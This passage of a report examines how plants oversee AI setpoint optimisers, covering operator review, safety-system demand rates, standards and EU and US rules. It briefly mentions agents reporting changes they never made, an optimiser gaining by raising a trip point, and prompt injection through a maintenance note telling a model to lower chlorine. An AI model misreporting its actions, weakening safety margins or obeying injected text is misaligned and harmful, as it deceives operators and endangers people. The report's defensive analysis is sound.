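Other studies also find that companies rely on the software around the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents. Practitioners made agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, and less through advances in algorithms. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a literature review, found that companies used agents most for software tasks whose results a computer can test objectively. If plants follow the same pattern, they will automate the proposals that are easy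 to check and leave people to handle those that are hard to check.

Interviews can show what a company requires, which tasks it keeps away from AI and where reviewers run out of time, but not how many bad proposals get through, because people can't report errors they never noticed. The formaldehyde experiment gives a reason for caution about self-reports, since participants' ratings of their own awareness didn't show a difference that questions during the run had revealed. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI.

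To measure how often operators catch bad proposals, a plant has to give them some that it knows are bad, preferably in a simulator. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to test people and algorithms together, including when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. The test needs many bad proposals, because an operator who catches all of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14% (upper limit at 95% confidence). It should also include good proposals, or an operator could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

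### What a reviewer needs

Operators need enough time to check each proposal. The cooling AI that Google and Trane tested in two buildings chose 12 settings every five minutes. A person who had to approve them all would have 25 seconds for each, and no time for other work. A plant could instead have operators approve a range once a shift and let the software adjust settings within it. The software would then be running in closed-loop mode inside that range, and the plant should assess it as such.

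People who approve changes also need information that doesn't come from the AI. Since agents sometimes report changes they never made, the operator should read the current setpoint directly from the controller. In the simulated timber kiln, a reviewer who saw only the drifting moisture reading would probably have been misled too. A second reviewer who relied on the same reading would add little, because the same error could mislead both.

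Operators must be able to refuse a change without proving that the AI is wrong. The screens in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues imitated RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prison officials use to assess the risk of reoffending. Confirming the AI's view took one click, and modifying it took a further choice. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether the extra step discourages disagreement, but a plant can easily make the two options equally quick. It can also make "hold the current setting" the default when nobody answers, if holding is safe.

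Skill at running the plant without the AI is harder to preserve. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports that more automation lowers mental workload but also weakens operators' ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations. None of the experiments described here followed operators for years, so they can't show how fast such skills fade. But operators can lose a lot of practice. Before the AI took over the ENEOS column, they adjusted its valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone hired since then may never have controlled it by hand.

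Regular manual shifts would keep operators in practice but use more steam. If AI control really uses 40% less steam than manual control, manual control uses about 67% more. One eight-hour manual shift in a 30-day month would raise that month's steam use by about 0.7%, and one for each of five crews would raise it by 3.7%. A simulator avoids the extra steam use and lets operators practise dangerous faults, but only those that somebody has thought to include.

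## What a separate safety system does and does not cover

Checkers and human reviewers both let some bad proposals through. Many companies therefore also argue that an AI may adjust the basic control system because a separate safety instrumented system will stop the process if a measurement crosses a limit. Accounts of the Fadhili gas plant, for example, stress that its interlocks stayed in place.

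### Why the argument is attractive

The argument for a separate safety system doesn't depend on how good the AI is. In the invented reactor, the independent safety system stops the feed at 95 °C whether the temperature rose because a pump failed, an operator mistyped a setpoint or an AI misread a trend. Engineers can test the system by sending it a false high reading and checking that the feed valve closes, but they can't test every proposal an AI might make. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the safety system stops the process instead of taking control of it.

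Two international standards support this reasoning. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires engineers to plan for control system failures. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, they may not assume that it will fail dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or count on it to reduce a risk by a factor of 10 or more. A plant designed this way doesn't rely on perfect control, so an imperfect AI seems not to make it less safe.

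The standard also requires the control system to be separate enough that its failures don't compromise the safety system. IEC has since published a second edition (2016), and plant staff should check the exact wording there.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety instrumented function is a chain of sensor, logic and valve that guards against one hazard. Each time the function has to act is called a demand, and its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't act when it should. The standards sort functions by this probability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face more than one demand a year, the standards also limit how often dangerous failures may occur.

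| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety valve may sit still for years, so nobody notices that it has stuck until a test or a demand reveals it. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the usual approximation for a function with a single chain of equipment:

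average probability of failure on demand = ½λT,

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The factor of ½ appears because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the reactor's safety function fails dangerously once in 100 years and engineers test it every year, its probability of failure on demand is ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. That puts it in SIL 2.

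Engineers then multiply by the number of demands:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the reactor's company tolerates 0.001 dangerous events a year, or one every 1,000 years. With one demand every ten years, the rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, which is half the target.

### When an optimiser causes more demands

The probability that a safety system fails when needed is a property of the system, but how often it is needed depends on how the plant runs. If the setpoint is 80 °C and the safety system acts at 95 °C, a disturbance has to add 15 °C to trigger it. If an optimiser raises the setpoint to 87 °C, a rise of 8 °C is enough.

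Smaller disturbances are usually more common. Suppose disturbances larger than 15 °C occur 0.1 times a year, and the frequency doubles each time this threshold is lowered by 3.5 °C. Disturbances larger than 8 °C then occur 0.4 times a year, and the rate of dangerous events becomes 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002 a year. The company misses its target by a factor of two, even though the safety system is unchanged and has passed every test.

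| Setpoint | Demands per year | Dangerous events per year | Within the target of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.10 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 82 °C | 0.15 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| 83.5 °C | 0.20 | 0.0010 | Exactly at it |
| 87 °C | 0.40 | 0.0020 | No |

To meet the target at 0.4 demands a year, the function needs a probability of failure of 0.0025. Both 0.0025 and 0.005 are in SIL 2, so an assessor who checks only that the function is "still SIL 2" would miss the problem.

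Plants often buy an optimiser to run nearer the limits. Rockwell Automation advertises that its predictive control software lets operations "push constraints to the limits" and reduces variability. One fair objection to the calculation is that steadier control can prevent some demands on the safety system. But a controller that removes small swings in temperature doesn't stop a cooling pump from breaking down. Whether demands rise or fall depends on which disturbances cause them, and a plant has to find that out from its own records.

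The original estimate of the demand rate may also have been too low. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a refinery heater whose safety function was expected to face a demand about every 30 years. With the reactor's target of 0.001 dangerous events a year, that estimate would permit a probability of failure of 0.03. If demands actually came every three years, there would be 0.01 dangerous events a year, ten times the target. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from the functional-safety consultancy exida, reports that an underestimate can put the real rate almost ten times over the tolerable limit while the function still meets its design criteria. It recommends never assuming fewer than one demand in ten years.

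### When demands become frequent

The simple multiplication fails if demands are frequent. King takes a function that fails dangerously once in 25 years, with yearly tests, and subjects it to 100 demands a year. The multiplication gives two dangerous events a year, which is impossible for a function that fails so rarely. His better formula for a single chain is

dangerous events per year = λ(1 − exp(−DT/2)),

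where D is the number of demands per year. For the invented reactor at 87 °C it gives 0.0018 instead of 0.0020, so the target is still out of reach. However high D goes, the result can't exceed λ, here 0.01 a year. This ceiling is a real limit on what a careless optimiser can do by causing demands, but in this case it is ten times the target. The ceiling also assumes that engineers repair the function after each failure and that frequent use doesn't wear it out.

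High demand rates also occur in real projects. In an oil and gas project that King describes, engineers expected few demands on the safety function for a vessel in the flare system, which burns off excess gas. Operators who had worked on similar equipment estimated about 22 a year. King's method required only SIL 1 for the function, while the simple multiplication called for SIL 2, which would have wasted money.

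The standards treat more than one demand a year as a different mode of operation, and an optimiser could raise a function's demand rate above that limit. According to *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), a SIL 2 function must then keep working with one hardware fault, which isn't required at lower demand rates. A function with a single sensor and valve would no longer comply. The reactor's function would also rate only SIL 1 in the table of levels, because one dangerous failure in 100 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

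More frequent testing can compensate up to a point. At 87 °C, testing the reactor's safety function twice a year instead of once would halve its probability of failure and bring the rate back to the target. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example of a flare system, the number of tests needed rises from about 4 a year at two demands to 36 a year at 20 demands. They consider testing this often unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment. They suggest that plants could count successful responses to real demands as tests.

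### Counting demands and narrowing the envelope

Supporters of the original argument can reasonably reply that the plant should count the demands and keep the AI away from settings that cause too many. Written standards already call for most of this. IEC 61511 requires a plant to compare its actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the risk assessment, and to monitor what caused each demand. Schneider Electric, which sells software for this purpose, notes that the second edition also requires plants to check whether safety functions perform in operation as designed.

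Counting demands is a slow way to detect an increase, though. If the optimiser has raised the reactor's demands to 0.4 a year, there is still a 45% chance of seeing none in the first two years. Suppose the company decides to investigate after two demands in five years. It would detect the increase only 59% of the time, and the plant would have spent those five years above its target. If demands had stayed at 0.1 a year, the same rule would lead to a false alarm 9% of the time.

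Engineers can learn faster by counting near misses. Under the assumption about disturbances, the temperature would pass 88 °C four times as often as 95 °C, so a change would show up sooner. They would still have to check that the two counts rise together, because a poorly tuned controller might push the temperature past only the lower level, while a failed pump might take it straight past both.

Limiting the setpoint before the AI starts is safer. In the invented plant, a maximum of 83.5 °C would use up the whole target, and a maximum of 82 °C would leave about a quarter of it for errors in the estimate. The checker can enforce either maximum with a simple range test. It could also simulate specific faults, such as a pump failure, from each proposed setting.

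The narrower range limits production because the optimiser can no longer use the faster reaction at 87 °C. A company that wants the extra production can pay for more testing or for another independent layer of protection, but it can't rely on the old safety calculation at the higher setpoint.

### Causes that disable control and protection together

The multiplication also assumes that a demand and a failure of the safety function are independent, which is not true if one fault causes both. Suppose the reactor's controller and safety logic shared a temperature sensor that failed by reading low once every 200 years on average. Dangerous events from this cause alone would occur 0.005 times a year, which is five times the target.

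IEC 61511 allows shared devices, but if a device's failure would both disable the control function and cause a demand, engineers may use it only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Adding an AI is a reason to redo that analysis, because an optimiser acting on a falsely low reading may keep raising the real temperature long after an operator would have become suspicious.

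Two sensors can still fail from the same cause. If they are the same model, they can have the same defect, and one technician can miscalibrate both. The standard gives the example of deposits that might plug both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. An AI could cause this kind of failure by proposing a lower operating temperature to save energy. If the cooler liquid left wax in the narrow pipes leading to both pressure sensors, the new setting would gradually disable the equipment meant to protect the plant from unsafe settings.

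Even rare shared causes matter. If one demand in 50 comes from a fault that also disables the safety function, those faults alone produce 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 dangerous events a year. Improving the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would not reduce that rate.

### Harm without a trip, and trips that cause harm

A safety system does not prevent damage that builds up below its trip point. An Emerson guide lists operating limits set for safety, environmental, equipment and product quality reasons. Only some of these limits have a safety function to enforce them.

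Suppose the reactor's wall corrodes by 0.1 mm a year at 80 °C, and the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. At 87 °C the wall would lose about 0.16 mm a year, and a corrosion allowance of 3 mm would last 18 years instead of 30. The temperature would never come near 95 °C. The thinner wall might also need a lower trip point.

An AI can also change how fast a dangerous situation develops. Suppose the reactor becomes dangerous at 110 °C and the heating stops one minute after the feed is closed. If the temperature is rising by 10 °C a minute at the trip point, it peaks at 105 °C. If the AI has chosen a more concentrated feed and the rise is 20 °C a minute, it peaks at 115 °C. In the second case, every part of the safety system has worked as specified, but too late. Counting demands wouldn't reveal this risk beforehand, so the permitted range has to cover the feed's concentration as well as the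 temperature.

A safety system can cause harm even when it correctly shuts equipment down. A chemical reactor is usually safest when it is off, but a town needs water and a hospital needs electricity. If AI-proposed settings quadruple the number of shutdowns at a water treatment plant, the safety system may prevent every dangerous overdose of chlorine while customers lose their supply four times as often. The company has to set a separate limit for lost service, because a target for dangerous events doesn't include it.

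Several shutdowns at once can be dangerous even if each is safe alone. IEC 61511 requires engineers to identify such combinations, such as many units releasing gas to the same flare. If one AI has moved ten units closer to their limits, a single hot afternoon or dip in the power supply could trip most of them. Their settings were probably less alike when ten separate crews ran them. The demand rate of each unit doesn't show the risk that they will trip together.

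### Proposals that change the safety system

All these examples leave the trip point at 95 °C. An optimiser rewarded for uninterrupted production would score better with a higher one. Raising it to 97 °C would prevent some shutdowns and immediately improve the production figures, but the smaller safety margin would become apparent only when something went wrong.

Software that can write only to the basic control system can't make this change itself, but it can recommend it to an engineer. Other recommendations look more routine but have the same effect. Suppose a maintenance AI suggests testing the reactor's safety valve every two years instead of every year, because the valve has passed its last ten tests. A planner would see this as a change to the maintenance calendar, but it would break the plant's safety target. The valve's probability of failure on demand would double to 0.01, which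 is outside the SIL 2 range, and at 82 °C the rate of dangerous events would rise to 0.0015 a year.

Ten successful tests are weak support for the longer interval. A valve that fails once in 100 years would pass ten yearly tests about 90% of the time, but one that fails once in 20 years would pass about 60% of the time.

Under IEC 61511, a plant has to authorise any modification to the safety system in advance and analyse its effect on safety. If the change affects safety, engineers go back to the earliest affected stage of the design work. For a new trip point, that could be the calculation of how quickly the reactor heats up. The engineers also record the reason for the change, the hazards concerned, the approvals and the tests. A language model might help to find the relevant documents, but its proposal should go through this procedure like any other request.

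### What management of change has to review

IEC 61511 also addresses changes outside the safety system. A note in the standard advises plants to review changes to the basic control system, equipment, process or operating conditions for their effect on the "nature or frequency of demands". Read literally, this could include every new setpoint. The cooling AI that Google and Trane tested chose new settings 288 times a day, which is too often for a committee to review each change.

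Plants already solve this problem for human operators by reviewing a range once and letting people work within it. The same approach can work for an AI, but a range that was acceptable for operators needs a new review before an optimiser uses it. The reactor's operators may have been allowed to go up to 90 °C for years but kept the setpoint near 80 °C out of habit, and the estimate of one demand in ten years was based on that habit. An optimiser may instead hold the setpoint at the top of the range all year.

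The review should assume the worst combination of settings the checker would accept, held for as long as it allows. If the plant meets its safety target under that assumption, individual adjustments that the checker accepts need no further review, though their quality still affects energy use and production.

The same principle applies to new versions of the AI. If the calculation covers the whole range whatever the AI does, it still holds after retraining. If it relies on the AI's behaviour, for example by assuming that the AI goes above 82 °C only in calm conditions, each new version needs a review because it may behave differently. Companies that retrain frequently therefore have good reason to rely on the limits of the range for protection.

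Some changes need a formal review even though no setpoint moves:

- giving the AI another parameter to adjust, or a wider range for an existing one
- changing the checker's model, limits or step sizes
- switching from advisory mode to closed-loop mode, if the safety calculation relied on operators to refuse bad proposals
- replacing a sensor that both the AI and the checker use
- altering the process itself, such as its solvent, feed or cooling equipment

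This much review may slow the first project considerably, and a company could argue that it will discourage useful improvements. Afterwards, though, the AI can make thousands of adjustments under a single approval, which is far less work than having an engineer assess each one.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies the AI

IEC 61511 dates from before the current kinds of industrial AI. International standards bodies addressed AI in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. It offers guidance and an example of a classification, with no binding requirements. The classification sorts AI by its role in safety:

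| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A neural network that decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnosis of a faulty safety sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that generates shutdown logic |
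| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, without automatic decisions | A program that searches a design for errors |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An optimiser that changes the number of demands |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A report-writing tool on an isolated network |

A separate safety system is not enough to support a supplier's claim that a setpoint optimiser is Level D. Level D requires both segregation and enough control over the AI's behaviour that it has no effect on the safety function, and separate hardware provides only the segregation. The report's own example of an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system" suggests that the optimiser is Level C.

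The classification is also based on how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A large language model that proposes setpoints would probably be in Class III, for which the classification gives no accepted route at Levels A to C. At Level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

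This gives companies a strong reason to restrict what the AI can do. If the reactor's checker holds the setpoint at or below 82 °C, and the safety calculation already assumes 82 °C all year, a bad model can't raise the demand rate above the calculated one. The wording would allow an assessor to accept Level D on that basis, or to insist on Level C because the AI still affects the demand rate below that maximum.

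In the report's example, AI at Levels A to C learns only during development, so an optimiser that retrains its model every day would be hard to fit into Level C. AI at Level D may keep learning in operation.

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's listing, its scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, as in the invented plant. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who claims in 2026 to comply with TS 22440 should have to state which draft, and companies shouldn't treat a draft as a settled requirement.

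### A safety case for one advisory system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented reactor, the stated use could be that an AI recommends setpoints between 78 and 82 °C, operators decide whether to apply them, and overheating causes fewer than 0.001 dangerous events a year. Whether a company must produce a safety case depends on the applicable law, but writing one exposes assumptions that a product brochure leaves out.

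| Claim | Evidence | Event that withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot write to the control or safety system | Network drawings; failed attempts to write from the AI's account | A setpoint change that no operator made |
| Even at 82 °C all year, demands stay at or below 0.15 a year | Plant records; simulated faults starting from 82 °C | Two demands in five years, or one from a cause missing from the analysis |
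| The safety function fails on at most 0.5% of demands | Yearly tests from sensor to valve; failure data for the equipment | A failed or overdue test |
| Few faults can disable control and protection together | Separate sensors of different makes, calibrated on different days | The two temperature sensors disagree by more than 1.5 °C |
| The limits match the present plant | A written reason for each limit, with the date of its last review | A new solvent, catalyst or cooling system |
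| Operation at 82 °C causes no unacceptable slow damage | Wall measurements and catalyst samples | Corrosion faster than the analysis assumed |

The claims don't depend on the operator's judgement. In the calculation, the plant meets its safety target even if the AI always recommends 82 °C and the operator always agrees. This matters because experiments give no reliable figure for how many bad proposals plant operators would catch. Operators are still useful for refusing recommendations that would waste energy or spoil the product.

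For the same reason, the 82 °C maximum belongs in the control system as well as in the AI. Otherwise an operator who reads "81.7" and types "87.1" would take the reactor outside the safety case. If operators sometimes need a higher setpoint during start-up, the safety case has to cover those hours.

The second claim needs the most scrutiny because its number is based on sparse records and an assumption about how often large disturbances occur. If disturbances were twice as frequent, the plant would face 0.3 demands a year at 82 °C and miss its target, with a result of 0.0015. An independent engineer should look for causes of overheating that the analysis missed. The shift crew remember which pumps have had problems, so they may be a better source for these causes than the AI's training data.

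The company should write down the withdrawal conditions before anyone has an interest in arguing about them. After a year of lower energy bills, a manager may be tempted to call a second trip bad luck. That could be true, since with an expected 0.15 demands a year, two or more in five years would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The company should accept that some withdrawals will turn out to have been unnecessary. In advisory mode they cause little disruption, because the operator only has to switch off the recommendations and return the setpoint to 80 °C, where the reactor ran for years before.

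Any shift supervisor should have the authority to suspend the recommendations immediately. Restoring them should require at least a written explanation of what happened and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the reactor's production. A move to closed-loop mode would need a new safety case, because the first claim would no longer be true.

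## What regulators and the law ask of infrastructure operators

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. A company can ignore it without penalty, although after an accident investigators might ask why it did.

The agencies advise companies to consider whether an established technology would do the job. If a company still wants AI, the agencies' advice on human involvement depends on whether the AI recommends actions or takes them. A plant can pass recommendations through its existing change process. When the AI takes actions itself, the agencies advise companies to limit its active control without a person involved, because of safety concerns and delays in the software. They warn that problems can escalate before operators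 notice them.

Where AI changes the control logic itself, regulators suggest building in points where a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a second sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger this intervention. At a waterworks, for example, the AI might normally adjust pump pressures alone but wait for an operator whenever two pressure sensors disagree or a main pump stops.

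The agencies also want companies to set safe operating bounds for their equipment, so that a drifting model or an attack can be detected when the equipment goes outside them. They advise companies to decide in advance when the plant will return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to include in its safety procedures how the AI can fail and how to bypass it. This advice assumes that the operators can still run the plant without the AI.

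Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If an AI writes setpoints through an operator's account, the log will list whoever was on shift as the person who raised the reactor temperature to 87 °C. A separate identity also lets investigators compare what an agent reported doing with what it did, which mattered at the Korean dry-room plant.

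The agencies are most direct about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. The guidance defines safety as physical safety, but it is still debatable which decisions count as safety decisions. Raising the trip point of the hypothetical reactor from 95 to 97 °C clearly is one. Choosing 81 °C instead of 80 °C, in a range that the company has already assessed at its worst point, probably isn't. Agents that resolve abnormal situations for the operator, which Honeywell announced in 2026, would come much closer to making safety decisions.

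### Connecting an AI to the control network

An AI needs data from the plant, and in closed-loop mode it also has to send values back. The agencies prefer that the control network push data out without granting lasting inbound access. When data must reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfers and storage areas that the company audits.

An AI adviser can work this way without much difficulty. The plant sends its readings to an outside server, where the AI calculates a setpoint. An operator reads the setpoint on a separate screen and types it in. An attacker who took over the server could mislead the operator but couldn't write to a controller.

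Google's 2018 cooling system, which sent settings from the cloud, is harder to fit into this pattern. One alternative is to run the AI inside the control network, as Emerson and Honeywell do with their language models. This avoids the cloud connection but puts complicated new software next to the controllers, and that software still needs a way to receive updates. Another is to have a small local program collect proposals from outside at fixed times. If the program accepts only a number for a named parameter and passes it to the checker, an attacker has few ways to exploit the connection.

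The agencies also list prompt injection among the risks of language models. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and a firewall may not stop this attack. For example, a contractor's maintenance note could contain an instruction to lower the chlorine setpoint. Fixed limits in the checker help because they apply whether the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

Some protection has to come from the supplier. The agencies recommend contracts that require the supplier to list the product's software components, disclose where its models run, and warn the operator of any signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should also be able to switch off AI features. Operators can get these terms much more easily before buying a control system than afterwards.

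### When the EU treats software as a safety component

Unlike the guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding, and it places its heaviest duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). The list does not include chemical production, so it does not cover a column like Evonik's. AI that protects a pressure vessel or a machine may still come under rules for those products.

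These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed infrastructure because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, software can now count as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them, whatever its purpose. Lawmakers excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, efficiency and automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

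Suppose a water company buys an AI that proposes lower pump pressures to save electricity. If the pressure falls too far, dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes, so a separate controller starts a backup pump when it reaches 2 bar. A second AI product adjusts that 2-bar limit as demand changes. The table gives the likely classification of these and two related arrangements.

| AI at the invented waterworks | Likely classification | Reason |
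|---|---|---|
| Recommends a pressure to save electricity; separate protection at 2 bar | Not high-risk | Its purpose is efficiency, and a bad proposal has to get past an operator and the backup pump |
| Applies the pressure itself; same protection | Uncertain | Its purpose is efficiency, but the backup pump is the only protection left |
| Applies the pressure itself; no separate protection | High-risk | Its failure could contaminate drinking water |
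| Sets the limit at which the backup pump starts | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |

An operator's approval probably would not take the last system out of the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists safety functions from the Commission's draft guidelines, and one of them is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. The Act exempts some systems with a narrow or supporting role from the high-risk class, but the law firm expects this exemption to be of little use for AI that directly protects infrastructure.

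The second row is uncertain because the official examples don't deal with it directly. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission web page based on the draft guidelines, excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk class, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It also excludes a program that forecasts electricity demand, since other systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, the backup pump would keep the pressure AI out of the high-risk class. But an AI that keeps the pressure low all year may increase the demands on the backup pump, and engineers would count that as an effect on safety even if a lawyer doesn't.

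The examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes an AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it does so to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if it does so for a human operator to check. A supplier whose product shows anomalies to an operator, who may then shut down a line, could cite either example.

Another excluded system forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability and cause supply malfunctions, but sees no direct link to harm. The link might be more direct if a malfunction cut power to a hospital.

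The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Some examples may also change, because the Commission published the draft in May, before the final wording of the amendment was adopted in July.

Under the draft, an AI system also counts as high-risk only if the company using it has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks and outside the rules at a smaller one. A company doesn't have to tell its supplier about its designation, but it can ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

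### Existing systems and machinery

An AI in use before the deadline is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a type and model rather than to each unit, so a supplier that sells one unit by 1 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This spares suppliers from certifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to sell early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to town-run waterworks.

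The amendment gives no examples of a significant change. Retraining a model on last month's data might not count, but switching an adviser to closed-loop mode seems much more likely to. A company that retrains every day should get the supplier's view in writing before the deadline.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but its requirements for high-risk AI will come later. The amendment to the AI Act removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's detailed duties. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

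The 2 August 2028 deadline also applies to AI that is a safety component of other regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment. An engineer therefore has to know what the AI protects before looking up its deadline. For example, the deadlines for software that protects a town's water supply and software that stops a packaging machine can be eight months apart.

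### Who has to produce the evidence in the EU

The AI Act places most of its obligations on the supplier, which it calls the provider. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation, and make sure that the system records events and that people can oversee it. For the listed infrastructure uses, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to check the system before it goes on sale.

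The company that uses the system has fewer duties than the company that builds it. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Engineers may need years of logs, however, to find the cause of slow damage, such as corrosion sped up by an AI setting. A company that builds an AI for its own plant takes on both sets of duties.

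The Act requires that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It does not require them to approve each action, so it does not forbid closed-loop mode. An AI that adjusts a protective limit every minute could in principle comply if the supplier can show that people can supervise it properly.

A company can also become the provider of a system it bought by giving it a new high-risk purpose. If the water company used its energy adviser to set the 2-bar limit, it would have to produce the supplier's share of the evidence itself. Under the amendment, the original supplier must then help with documents, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A company should therefore read the supplier's terms before using a general-purpose language model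 for anything protective.

A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the supplier's declaration covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the evidence addresses protection against attacks, not whether the setpoints are suitable.

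### The stricter regime for nuclear power

Nuclear regulators already required a documented justification for almost every safety limit when they turned to AI. In 2024 the US, UK and Canadian regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which gives principles but imposes no new duties. The regulators advise developers to match their precautions to the consequences of a failure and to the AI's autonomy. A tool that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer would need far less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling by itself.

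The binding rules are older and apply whether or not a plant uses AI. A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set safety limits and the conditions under which the plant may run. The operator needs the regulator's approval to change these specifications. US rules have also long required approval for other changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident the plant has already analysed. At the invented reactor, an optimiser quadrupled the rate of dangerous events without changing the safety system, an increase that a nuclear operator would have had great difficulty describing as minimal.

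In the UK, nuclear site licence conditions require the operator to identify limits in a safety case and run the plant within them. The operator must also review modifications according to their importance for safety. An AI supplier can contribute test results, but the licence holder remains responsible for the evidence.

The main difference from the AI Act's rules for infrastructure is that a nuclear operator must justify the change at its particular plant. Under the Act, a water company's supplier may assess its own product and start selling it. The nuclear approach takes longer, but it can catch problems that no supplier would know about, such as a worn pump or a limit whose original reason has been forgotten.

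### NIST's unfinished work and the rules for electricity

In the United States, NIST is preparing advice on AI for all critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would write a profile, which adapts its general framework for AI risks to one field. The note's examples include optimisers that "degrade gracefully" in bad conditions and alert human supervisors, and monitoring software that detects when a plant has moved outside the conditions for which the AI was verified.

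Sheh and Stanley also say that infrastructure needs predictable ("deterministic") behaviour, which could be difficult to get from language models. Their two-page note contains no tests or numerical limits that an operator could apply. They ask companies to describe their uses of AI and the gaps in existing advice.

NIST's general framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is also under revision, and its *Cyber AI Profile* is a preliminary draft. Operators may find this work under a new name because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence", according to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*. NIST's frameworks are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

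The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and US electricity companies must follow those that the federal energy regulator approves. For important control systems, a company must document why it permits each kind of network access and block the rest by default. It must also staff its grid control rooms with certified operators. These duties still apply when a company buys an AI. The company has to show compliance, so it needs enough information from the supplier to explain every connection the AI uses.

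| Rules or advice | Status in October 2026 | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of December 2025 | Advice | Nobody by law; it is addressed to operators |
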